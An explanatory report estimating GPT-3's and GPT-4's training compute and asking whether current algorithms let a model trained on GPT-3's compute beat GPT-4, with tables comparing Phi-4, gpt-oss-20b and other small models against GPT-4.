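# Can current algorithms train a model better than GPT-4 on GPT-3's compute, and what does algorithmic progress imply?

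## GPT-3, GPT-4 and the difference in training compute

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 was much more capable, in large part because OpenAI trained it with more computation, usually estimated at about 67 times as much. Developers have since found better ways to design models, choose the text they learn from and run the training, and each improvement lowers the computation needed for a given result. If the improvements since GPT-4 have together reduced that computation by a factor of more than 67, a developer limited to GPT-3's computation could now train a model better than the original GPT-4.

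A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two real numbers. Faster chips perform the same number of operations sooner and more cheaply, so the price of a GPT-3-sized run falls even when training methods don't improve.

### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The training dataset included about 3 billion tokens from English-language Wikipedia and 410 billion from filtered web pages.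 Training went through the Wikipedia text more than three times but covered less than half of the web text.

Most training compute is used in pre-training. The training program takes a passage of real text, computes the model's probabilities for the next token at every position, and compares them with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. The measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or 2.08; at 1/7 the loss would be 1.95. Developers compute the loss on held-out text, which the training run never used, because a low loss on the training text could come from memorising it.

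Pre-training yields a base model, which will continue any text but may answer a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models. The pre-training compute of GPT-3 and GPT-4 is therefore close to their total training compute.

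### The count for GPT-3

The compute of a pre-training run follows from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is what a single parameter costs while the program processes a single token. Computing the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, another 4. For GPT-3 that gives

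6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues calculated 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP because they used the unrounded parameter count, 174.6 billion. They left out the attention operation, in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another, and which typically accounts for less than 10 percent of the total. The figure for GPT-3's compute is therefore about as reliable as such figures get.

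Newer models may use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills its database, therefore counts only the active parameters, the ones a token uses.

With the same compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text, and the smaller model is often better. *Scaling AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of Google's Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on more data and outperformed larger models. Compute is therefore a better measure than size. By convention, training compute includes only the final training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the total compute for developing a model, including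 experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

### The estimate for GPT-4

GPT-4's training compute can't be calculated from published numbers. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. The commonly used figure, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is an estimate by Epoch AI, which multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

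Those inputs are second-hand. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote up what they had gathered from "many sources" for the paying readers of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and the details soon leaked. The leaked text has OpenAI running about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent of peak speed. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual training precision, so the middle of those ranges gives

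25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 6 × parameters × tokens rule also gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports about 1.8 trillion parameters, 16 experts of about 111 billion each with two in use at a time, and some 13 trillion training tokens. Two experts plus the roughly 55 billion parameters that all tokens share make about 277 billion active parameters, and 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion is 2.2 × 10²⁵. (Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters would overstate the compute nearly sevenfold, at 1.4 × 10²⁶.) The agreement is only weak confirmation, since the inputs to both estimates come from the same leak. A separate hint comes from the developer Inflection, which said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Its previous model had used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If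 Inflection-2.5 used at least that much, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ or more, though Inflection may itself have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

Dividing 2.1 × 10²⁵ by 3.15 × 10²³ gives the gap of 67.

Nearly all the uncertainty in that ratio comes from the GPT-4 figure. Epoch AI cites GPT-4 as an example of its "Speculative" grade, which means a 90 percent interval extending a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that interval puts the gap anywhere from 2 to about 2,000, but the grade is coarse and the extremes are hard to believe. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, so a run 31 times larger over the same months would have needed about $25 billion of hardware in 2022. A run barely twice the size of GPT-3's would fit badly with the hundredfold scale-up that Patel and Wong say OpenAI was aiming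 for. An error of a factor of two is more realistic, and would put the gap somewhere between 33 and 134.

### GPT-4 as OpenAI released it

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI tested and adjusted it until March 2023. Most of its training data dates from before September 2021. The model accepts images as well as text. OpenAI claimed "human-level performance" on a range of professional and academic tests, but acknowledged that the model was less capable than people in many real situations and still made up facts. OpenAI compared it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

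| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| SAT Math | 590 of 800 | 700 of 800 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 30 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K (grade-school word problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
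| Leetcode programming problems, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Leetcode programming problems, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 did well on tests that needed only broad knowledge and a few steps of reasoning, but poorly on hard programming and competition mathematics. Its Codeforces rating was below the 5th percentile of human competitors, and it scored slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, which is easier than the AMC 12. A later model could therefore beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on some of these tests and hardly at all on others.

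The GSM-8K score should be discounted because OpenAI included part of that benchmark's training questions in the pre-training data. The company recommended treating the result as somewhere between a fair test and one the model had been deliberately trained for.

The scores on MMLU, GSM-8K and HumanEval are for the base model. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of the exams before and after post-training. It averaged 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions (AMC 12 rose from 20 to 32 percent, SAT Math fell from 91 to 86), but on this evidence the exam results came almost entirely from pre-training, the stage that the compute estimate covers.

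GPT-4 is also a natural milestone because rivals took so long to pass it. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. No model since has led for nearly as long.

### Scaling laws and efficiency gains

When developers train a series of models of increasing size by one recipe, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Brown and colleagues found it holding, with only slight deviations, up to the full size of GPT-3. For GPT-4 OpenAI used the form

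L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute and L the loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. OpenAI fitted this curve to small models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it shortly after the big run began to predict the final loss on a body of the company's own code. The prediction was accurate. Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder. OpenAI forecast the pass rate on most groups of HumanEval problems well, yet GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest group.

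A better training method shifts the whole curve. Suppose a new method reaches every level of loss with half the compute the old one needed. Its efficiency gain is 2, and a run of 10²³ FLOP with the new method reaches the same loss as a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP with the old. Epoch AI describes effective compute as the efficiency gain times the actual training compute, so the new curve is a(2C)ᵇ + c. The table shows the shift with invented constants (b = −0.1, c = 1.6, and a chosen so that the old method has a loss of 2.00 at 10²³ FLOP).

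| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.07 |
| 10²³ | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.92 | 1.90 |

The new method reaches a loss of 1.97 with 10²³ FLOP, while the old one needs 2 × 10²³. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the curve shifts left by a factor of 2 and keeps its shape. The curves are also quite flat. In the table, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 0.1, so a small improvement in loss can correspond to a large reduction in the compute needed.

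A training run with GPT-3's compute would need a 67-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to match GPT-4's effective compute. That gain has to be measured against GPT-4's methods. GPT-4 already used improvements that OpenAI had made or adopted after GPT-3, so those improvements don't count towards the 67. Gains measured against GPT-3's methods therefore overstate how much of the gap has closed.

The parallel shift is also a simplification. Some methods are scale-dependent, saving little compute in a small run and a great deal in a large one, so the curve becomes steeper as it shifts. A gain measured in an experiment of 10¹⁸ FLOP may therefore differ from the gain in a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

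### Why forecasters ask

The largest companies don't need to save compute when training a model of GPT-4's size. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) describes what a single site could do in one month. Forecasters care about what can be done with GPT-3's compute because it separates progress in methods from progress that comes from more money and chips. Epoch AI argues that if methods improve fast, leading laboratories could build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, with much less compute than today's methods would need, and so perhaps much sooner. Rivals could also catch up soon after a breakthrough, provided they can copy it. Fast improvement could also spread dangerous abilities, since novices might have enough compute to train a model that can help them make a biological weapon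 not long after the best models can do so. The speed of improvement also matters to the dispute over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve the methods that produce their successors, which then improve the methods further.

The question is practical because GPT-3's compute is affordable. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, with the price of the chips spread over their useful life. One sixty-seventh of that is about $600,000, which is within reach of a university department or a small company, and newer chips would lower the cost further.

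## Deciding what the question asks

Many developers could afford to try to beat GPT-4 using GPT-3's compute, but they might disagree about whether the attempt had worked. A far larger model might have generated the training text, or the new model might do better at mathematics but answer fewer factual questions correctly. Whether such a result counts depends on which compute is included in the total, which methods the developer may use, what kind of performance matters and how long the model may run to produce an answer.

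### Which compute counts

The 67-fold compute gap is between the final training runs of GPT-4 and GPT-3, so the new model should also get one final run, of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That budget has to include post-training. Leaving it out makes little difference for GPT-4, but it matters for reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI gives a rough illustration in which $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the newer post-training does as well as $200 million of pre-training with the older kind of post-training. If a developer then raised its post-training spending to match its pre-training spending, it would use twice the compute shown by a pre-training figure.

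If the budget also had to cover failed runs and experiments, between 0.8 × 10²³ and 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP would be left for the final run, based on Cottier and colleagues' range for total development compute. It's also unclear whose experiments to count. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. A developer who reads about the innovations afterwards doesn't need to run any of those experiments. It is therefore reasonable to leave out research compute when asking what someone could train today, though the answer is then a poor guide to how much compute it took to discover the methods.

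Larger models that supply training text are harder to deal with. The usual count ignores both the compute that trained the larger model and the compute it used to write. The writing alone can exceed the budget. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with GPT-4's estimated 277 billion active parameters would need

2 × (2.77 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

to write a trillion tokens, nearly twice the compute of GPT-3's whole training run. Epoch AI points out that when researchers count only the small model's compute, this help shows up in their figures as a large efficiency gain.

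### Which methods count as current

In a narrow sense, an algorithm is the design of the model plus the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training. Most studies of algorithmic progress also include better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. (Patel here is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the Patel who wrote up the GPT-4 leak.) At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed for the same test results by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Those gains are measured from 2019 methods, so they can't be compared with the factor of 67, but they show how little of the progress would remain if "algorithms" excluded data.

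Because the budget is in FLOP, engineering work that speeds up a training run without reducing the number of operations doesn't count. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates changes to the learning algorithm from "optimizations" that fit a training run to particular hardware. If engineers raise the share of peak speed that the chips achieve from 40 to 60 percent, the run finishes in two-thirds of the time but performs the same number of operations, so the model is no better for a given number of FLOP. Companies often mix the two kinds of gain. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing a twofold "compute multiplier" as getting a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. Amodei includes ways of running the model more efficiently on the hardware, so such a multiplier may partly reflect savings that don't reduce the FLOP count.

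The answer may also depend on whether unpublished methods count. Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold, and companies don't publish all of them. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports results from an in-house recipe that needs less than a tenth of the compute of the leading base models with downloadable weights. Magic is a small company by the field's standards. Such recipes should count if the question is whether anyone can do this today. Someone worried about how many groups could build a GPT-4-level model should look at published methods first, and may get a different answer.

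### What it means to beat GPT-4

The choice of test could decide the answer on its own, because a challenger can win easily by specialising in what GPT-4 did badly, such as competitive programming. Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, compared estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had been falling. The usual rate was 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on loss, MMLU and GPQA (a set of hard science questions), and more than tenfold a year in mathematics and coding. If those rates had held from GPT-4's release until December 2026, the total reduction would have been about 30- to 110-fold on the general measures and more than 5,000-fold in mathematics and coding. The required 67-fold reduction falls inside the general range and far below the figure for mathematics and coding.

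A broad set of tests is a better basis for comparison than factual recall, agentic work or users' votes alone, provided that the answers weren't in the new model's training data. A small model may reason well but store few facts, so factual recall can understate its ability. Agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, is closer to what people now use AI for, but OpenAI didn't train the original GPT-4 for it the way developers train models now. Users' votes between two answers partly reward tone and layout.

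The question also needs a rule for how much compute the model can spend on each answer. A model with a tenth of GPT-4's active parameters can write ten times as many tokens for roughly the same compute, and longer working raises scores, especially in mathematics. Capping the compute per answer at GPT-4's level would test whether the new model can beat GPT-4 without using more compute to answer. Without a cap, the test is only whether a small training run can produce the capability at all.

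### Three versions of the question

These choices could produce dozens of questions. Three are enough to sort most of the evidence.

| Version | Limit on training compute | What is compared | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the model's final run, post-training included; larger models may supply data | Scores on a broad set of tests | A model with documented compute that beats the March 2023 GPT-4 on tests it hasn't seen |
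| Strict | The same limit for the model and, separately, for every model that supplied its training data | Scores on a broad set of tests | The same result, with a full record of where the training data came from |
| Loss | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for the base model | Loss on the same text | A lower loss than GPT-4's base model on text that neither model trained on |

One successful model is enough to answer yes to the permissive version, but the failures of existing models don't justify answering no. Developers rarely use their best methods in a run of this size and also stop training at the point that gives the most capability for the compute. Lifland looked for lower-compute models to compare with Google's Chinchilla (5.76 × 10²³ FLOP) and found only one suitable pairing of model and benchmark. Neither the permissive nor the strict version limits the compute used per answer, so beating GPT-4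 is more impressive if the model uses no more compute per answer than GPT-4 does.

The strict version needs records that developers seldom publish. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, from their main analysis, but public information often doesn't reveal which models are distilled. A developer's promise to use only web text isn't enough either, because pages written since late 2022 include plenty of text from ChatGPT and its successors. The cleanest test would be to train a new model on text from before then, with any synthetic data written by models that also stayed within the compute budget.

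The loss version avoids arguments about exams and post-training but needs care with units. Models cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,200 bytes equally well, with a total error of 624 in the units of −ln *p*. If one model cuts the passage into 300 tokens, its loss per token is 2.08. If the other cuts it into 400, its loss is 1.56, although it is no better at predicting the passage. Researchers get round this with bits per byte:

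bits per byte = total error ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models score 0.75. The choice of text still matters, because a model predicts text better if it trained on similar material. Patel and Han varied the training data between models, so they compared test scores instead of losses.

Magic compared models by bits per byte. Its model, trained with about half of GPT-3's compute, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base on held-out code (0.202 each), was slightly worse on research papers (0.407 against 0.404) and was better on mathematics problems (0.647 against 0.678). If DeepSeek's model predicts such text better than GPT-4's base model did, the answer to the loss version is yes, at least for these kinds of text. It probably does, since it is a 2026 model and GPT-4 finished training in 2022. But outsiders can't measure GPT-4's base model because OpenAI hasn't released it.

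OpenAI could test whether a new model trained with GPT-3's compute has a lower loss than GPT-4's base model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the losses (also called log-perplexities) that the company recently published for 13 base models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Making the same measurement for GPT-4's base model and the new model would settle the question for code, though not for ordinary prose.

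### Catch-up and frontier progress

A model that beat GPT-4 on GPT-3's compute would be an example of catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model has already reached. Estimating how soon a small laboratory could train a GPT-4-level model requires the rate of catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability that better methods can achieve with a given amount of compute. Its rate is needed to forecast how far the leading companies could get if their chip supply stopped growing.

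Catch-up is much easier to observe than frontier progress, because it takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what would have happened if, say, OpenAI had used its 2022 methods with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Nobody did this, so researchers train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate.

Distillation is one reason catch-up progress can differ from progress at the frontier. If the largest model in the world used 10²⁵ FLOP, its outputs can help a follower match it with much less compute. But as Epoch AI notes, they don't give anyone a model better than the best one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland, who wants to forecast the best models, excludes distillation for that reason. Excluding it would be a mistake for catch-up, because developers who are behind will use the larger models. Followers also know that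 the result is possible, and often know roughly how the leader achieved it.

Scale has the opposite effect, because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, and a test at GPT-3's compute would understate what they do for the largest ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grew by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 2.7 at GPT-3's compute. A test at that size could also miss a method that only starts to help above 10²⁴ FLOP. Measured gains also depend on the starting point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two scale-dependent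 changes, the switch to the transformer and the better balance between model size and training text that Chinchilla introduced. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both transformers, so the first change doesn't count toward progress between them.

So a yes to the permissive version is good evidence about catch-up but weak evidence about the frontier. A yes to the strict version would be better evidence about the frontier, because no stronger model would have helped, but it would still come from a run far smaller than the largest ones.

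### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

In April 2025 a critic of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very fast AI progress, offered to bet that training wouldn't become more efficient as quickly as the forecast implied, which the critic put at 4.6-fold a year. The critic wanted to measure from Chinchilla. Another commenter suggested GPT-4 instead, reasoning that it was two years old, so a model with a tenth of its compute should by now do at least as well on agentic tasks such as repairing software. The commenter added that such a model already existed, either DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in December 2024, or R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it. The two agreed on most of the facts but not on whether the bet was settled.

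The critic and the commenter first had to deal with the size of the saving. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, a sixfold saving rather than a tenfold one. The critic replied that even algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year would have produced a ninefold saving over the 21 months between the releases. The commenter thought the shortfall mattered less because V3 was substantially better than GPT-4, and a model that only matched GPT-4 would have needed less compute. That is fair, and Lifland later treated the two models as showing a rate of more than 2.8-fold a year. But the proposed bet asked for a model that performed "similarly well (or better)" and had no rule for converting extra performance into saved compute. The bet also didn't mention post-training, so the two had to clear up how much compute R1's extra training used. The commenter put it at about a sixth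 of V3's, which would bring the saving down to 5.3-fold if counted.

The critic also mentioned, without pressing the point, the common belief that V3 had learned from the outputs of other companies' models. The question left open whether larger models may supply training data. If they may, the suspicion is irrelevant; otherwise, V3 can't count until DeepSeek shows where its data came from.

The longest argument was about whether GPT-4 was itself efficient. The critic said that it never was, so beating it proved little about progress. The commenter answered that people widely believed it to be efficient for its time and that rivals had taken a long time to match it. They hadn't decided whether the target was GPT-4 itself or the best model that anyone could have trained with the same compute. For the question of whether a model can beat GPT-4, the target is GPT-4 itself, however efficient it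 was. The leaked figures do give the critic's view of its efficiency some support. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-4 on about 47 per active parameter, which suggests that OpenAI gave up some training efficiency for a smaller model that was cheaper to run. DeepSeek made the same tradeoff to a much greater degree, training V3 on about 400 tokens per active parameter, so correcting both models for this would probably increase V3's advantage.

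V3 doesn't settle any of the three versions of the bet, because its training used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11 times GPT-3's compute.

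## Comparing models trained on GPT-3's compute with GPT-4

DeepSeek-V3 used too much training compute for this test, but other developers have trained models with roughly the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The best documented is gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It is far better than the March 2023 GPT-4 at science questions, competition mathematics and programming, but it is slightly worse on MMLU and can't read images. By the end of 2024, models trained with this much compute had roughly matched GPT-4 without long reasoning.

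### Estimating compute from size and training text

Developers rarely publish a FLOP figure, but most state a model's size and many state how much text they trained it on. The rule used for GPT-3, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives the compute. We can also use the rule to find which models are worth checking, by calculating how many tokens a model of each size can train on with GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

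| Active parameters | Training tokens that use up GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 0.3 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 3 trillion |
| 7 billion | 7.5 trillion |
| 3 billion | 17.5 trillion |
| 1.5 billion | 35 trillion |

Estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two, so it makes sense to consider any model trained on about 1.5 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, released in September 2025, is an easy case. Its name gives both sizes: 80 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Alibaba trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pre-training compute was

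6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP,

or 14 percent less than GPT-3's. The figure leaves out post-training, in which Alibaba turned the base model into an ordinary assistant and a separate reasoning model.

### Estimating compute from chip-hours

The same rule doesn't work for gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters, because OpenAI gives the size of its training data only as "trillions of tokens". However, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and the smaller one "almost 10x fewer", or slightly more than 210,000. As with GPT-4, the compute is the chip time multiplied by the peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves.

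An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it relies on a shortcut for skipping zeros that language-model training rarely uses.) If OpenAI achieved 40 percent of the peak, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, the result is

210,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is 5 percent below GPT-3's compute. Renting the chips at $2 to $4 per chip per hour would cost $420,000 to $840,000, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of about $600,000 for a run of this size.

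The weak point of this estimate is the assumed 40 percent utilisation, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. We can check it against the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI lists at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that much computation in 2.1 million chip-hours, OpenAI would have needed 66 percent utilisation at 16-bit precision, which is more than large runs usually achieve. At 8-bit precision, where an H100 is twice as fast, 33 percent would have been enough. If OpenAI also trained the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, at 8-bit precision and 33 percent utilisation, it used about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.6 times GPT-3's compute.

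The other check suggests a lower figure. The larger model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so it needs only 1.4 times as many operations per token as the smaller one, yet it took ten times as many chip-hours. If utilisation was equal, OpenAI must have trained it on seven times as much text. At 40 percent utilisation that would be 97 trillion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with "trillions". More likely, the chips spent much of the larger run waiting for data from one another, a common problem in mixture-of-experts models with many experts. If the smaller run had the same problem to a lesser degree and achieved only 20 percent of peak, its compute was 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A fair range for gpt-oss-20b is therefore 1.5 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3's compute falls well within it.

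It's also unclear whether the chip-hours include post-training. OpenAI reports them under pre-training, and its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes a later "high-compute" stage of reinforcement learning without giving its size. If the chip-hours exclude that stage and it used as much compute as pre-training, the total would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would exceed the permissive version's budget, but it would still be only one thirty-fifth of GPT-4's compute.

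### Models that answer without long reasoning

Older small models avoid this problem because Epoch AI estimates that post-training typically added only about 1 percent to their compute. They also answer much as GPT-4 did, without writing thousands of words of reasoning first.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to compare models on many benchmarks at once. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a score means nothing on its own, but a 10-point gap should in theory represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The scores below all come from one version of the index, published in mid-2026.

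| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 2.6 | 113.2 | 109.6–116.3 |
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | November 2023 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 | 116.8 | 111.9–120.1 |
| Llama 3-8B (Meta) | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.3 | 116.1 | 112.7–118.5 |
| phi-3-medium (Microsoft) | April 2024 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 | 120.9 | 117.5–124.1 |
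| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 | 119.4 | 115.4–122.9 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 3.0 | 131.0 | 127.8–135.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 121.7 | 118.4–125.2 |
| GPT-4, original version | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |

Scores are comparable only within one version of the index, because the whole scale has shifted between versions. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* now lists the original GPT-4 at 122, tied with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. On the mid-2026 version, the two models scored 125.8 and 125.4. Comparing GPT-4's current score with phi-3-medium's mid-2026 score would make phi-3-medium appear only a point behind.

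No model in the table trained on less than twice GPT-3's compute matches the original GPT-4. The closest, phi-3-medium, is 5 points behind it, but less than a point behind the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months later. Phi-4 is 5 points ahead of the original but was trained on three times GPT-3's compute.

Would Phi-4 still have won with a third of the compute? Families of models that a developer trained with similar methods at different sizes give a rough idea of what the cut would cost. Between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B the index rises by 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models it rises by 9.3 points. Cutting Phi-4's compute to GPT-3's level means a reduction of 0.47 on a scale where a tenfold cut counts as 1, so the loss would be between

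0.47 × 4.3 ≈ 2.0 and 0.47 × 9.3 ≈ 4.4 points.

A model trained with Phi-4's methods would then score about 127 to 129, one to three points above GPT-4. That lead is smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, so it is better to call the result a tie. Microsoft also relied heavily on text written by larger models, which the permissive version of the question allows. Still, the table shows fast improvement with nearly constant compute. Phi-4 came out 17 months after Llama 2-70B and scores 18 points higher.

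There is less evidence about base models, because developers often publish scores only for the finished assistant. The best evidence comes from Magic, whose base model used about half of GPT-3's compute and roughly matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting held-out text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 60 times as much as Magic's model. That ratio is close to the 67-fold gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is from 2026, is newer than GPT-4.

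### How gpt-oss-20b compares with GPT-4

By the time gpt-oss-20b was released, small models could also reason at length before answering. Users can set gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and it reasons for longer at higher settings. OpenAI published no scores for the base model, so the low setting is the closest available match to how GPT-4 answered. The table gives results without tools, except on agentic tests. A dash means there is no comparable GPT-4 score.

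| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 3 × 10²³ | about 3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 80.4% | 85.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 36% | 56.8% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | – | 42.1% | 92.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | – | 37.1% | 91.7% |
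| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 392 | 1,366 | 2,230 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | – | 37.4% | 60.7% |
| Tau-bench Retail (customer service with tools) | – | 35.0% | 54.8% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.3.2 | 7 (estimate) | 10 (estimate) | 9 |

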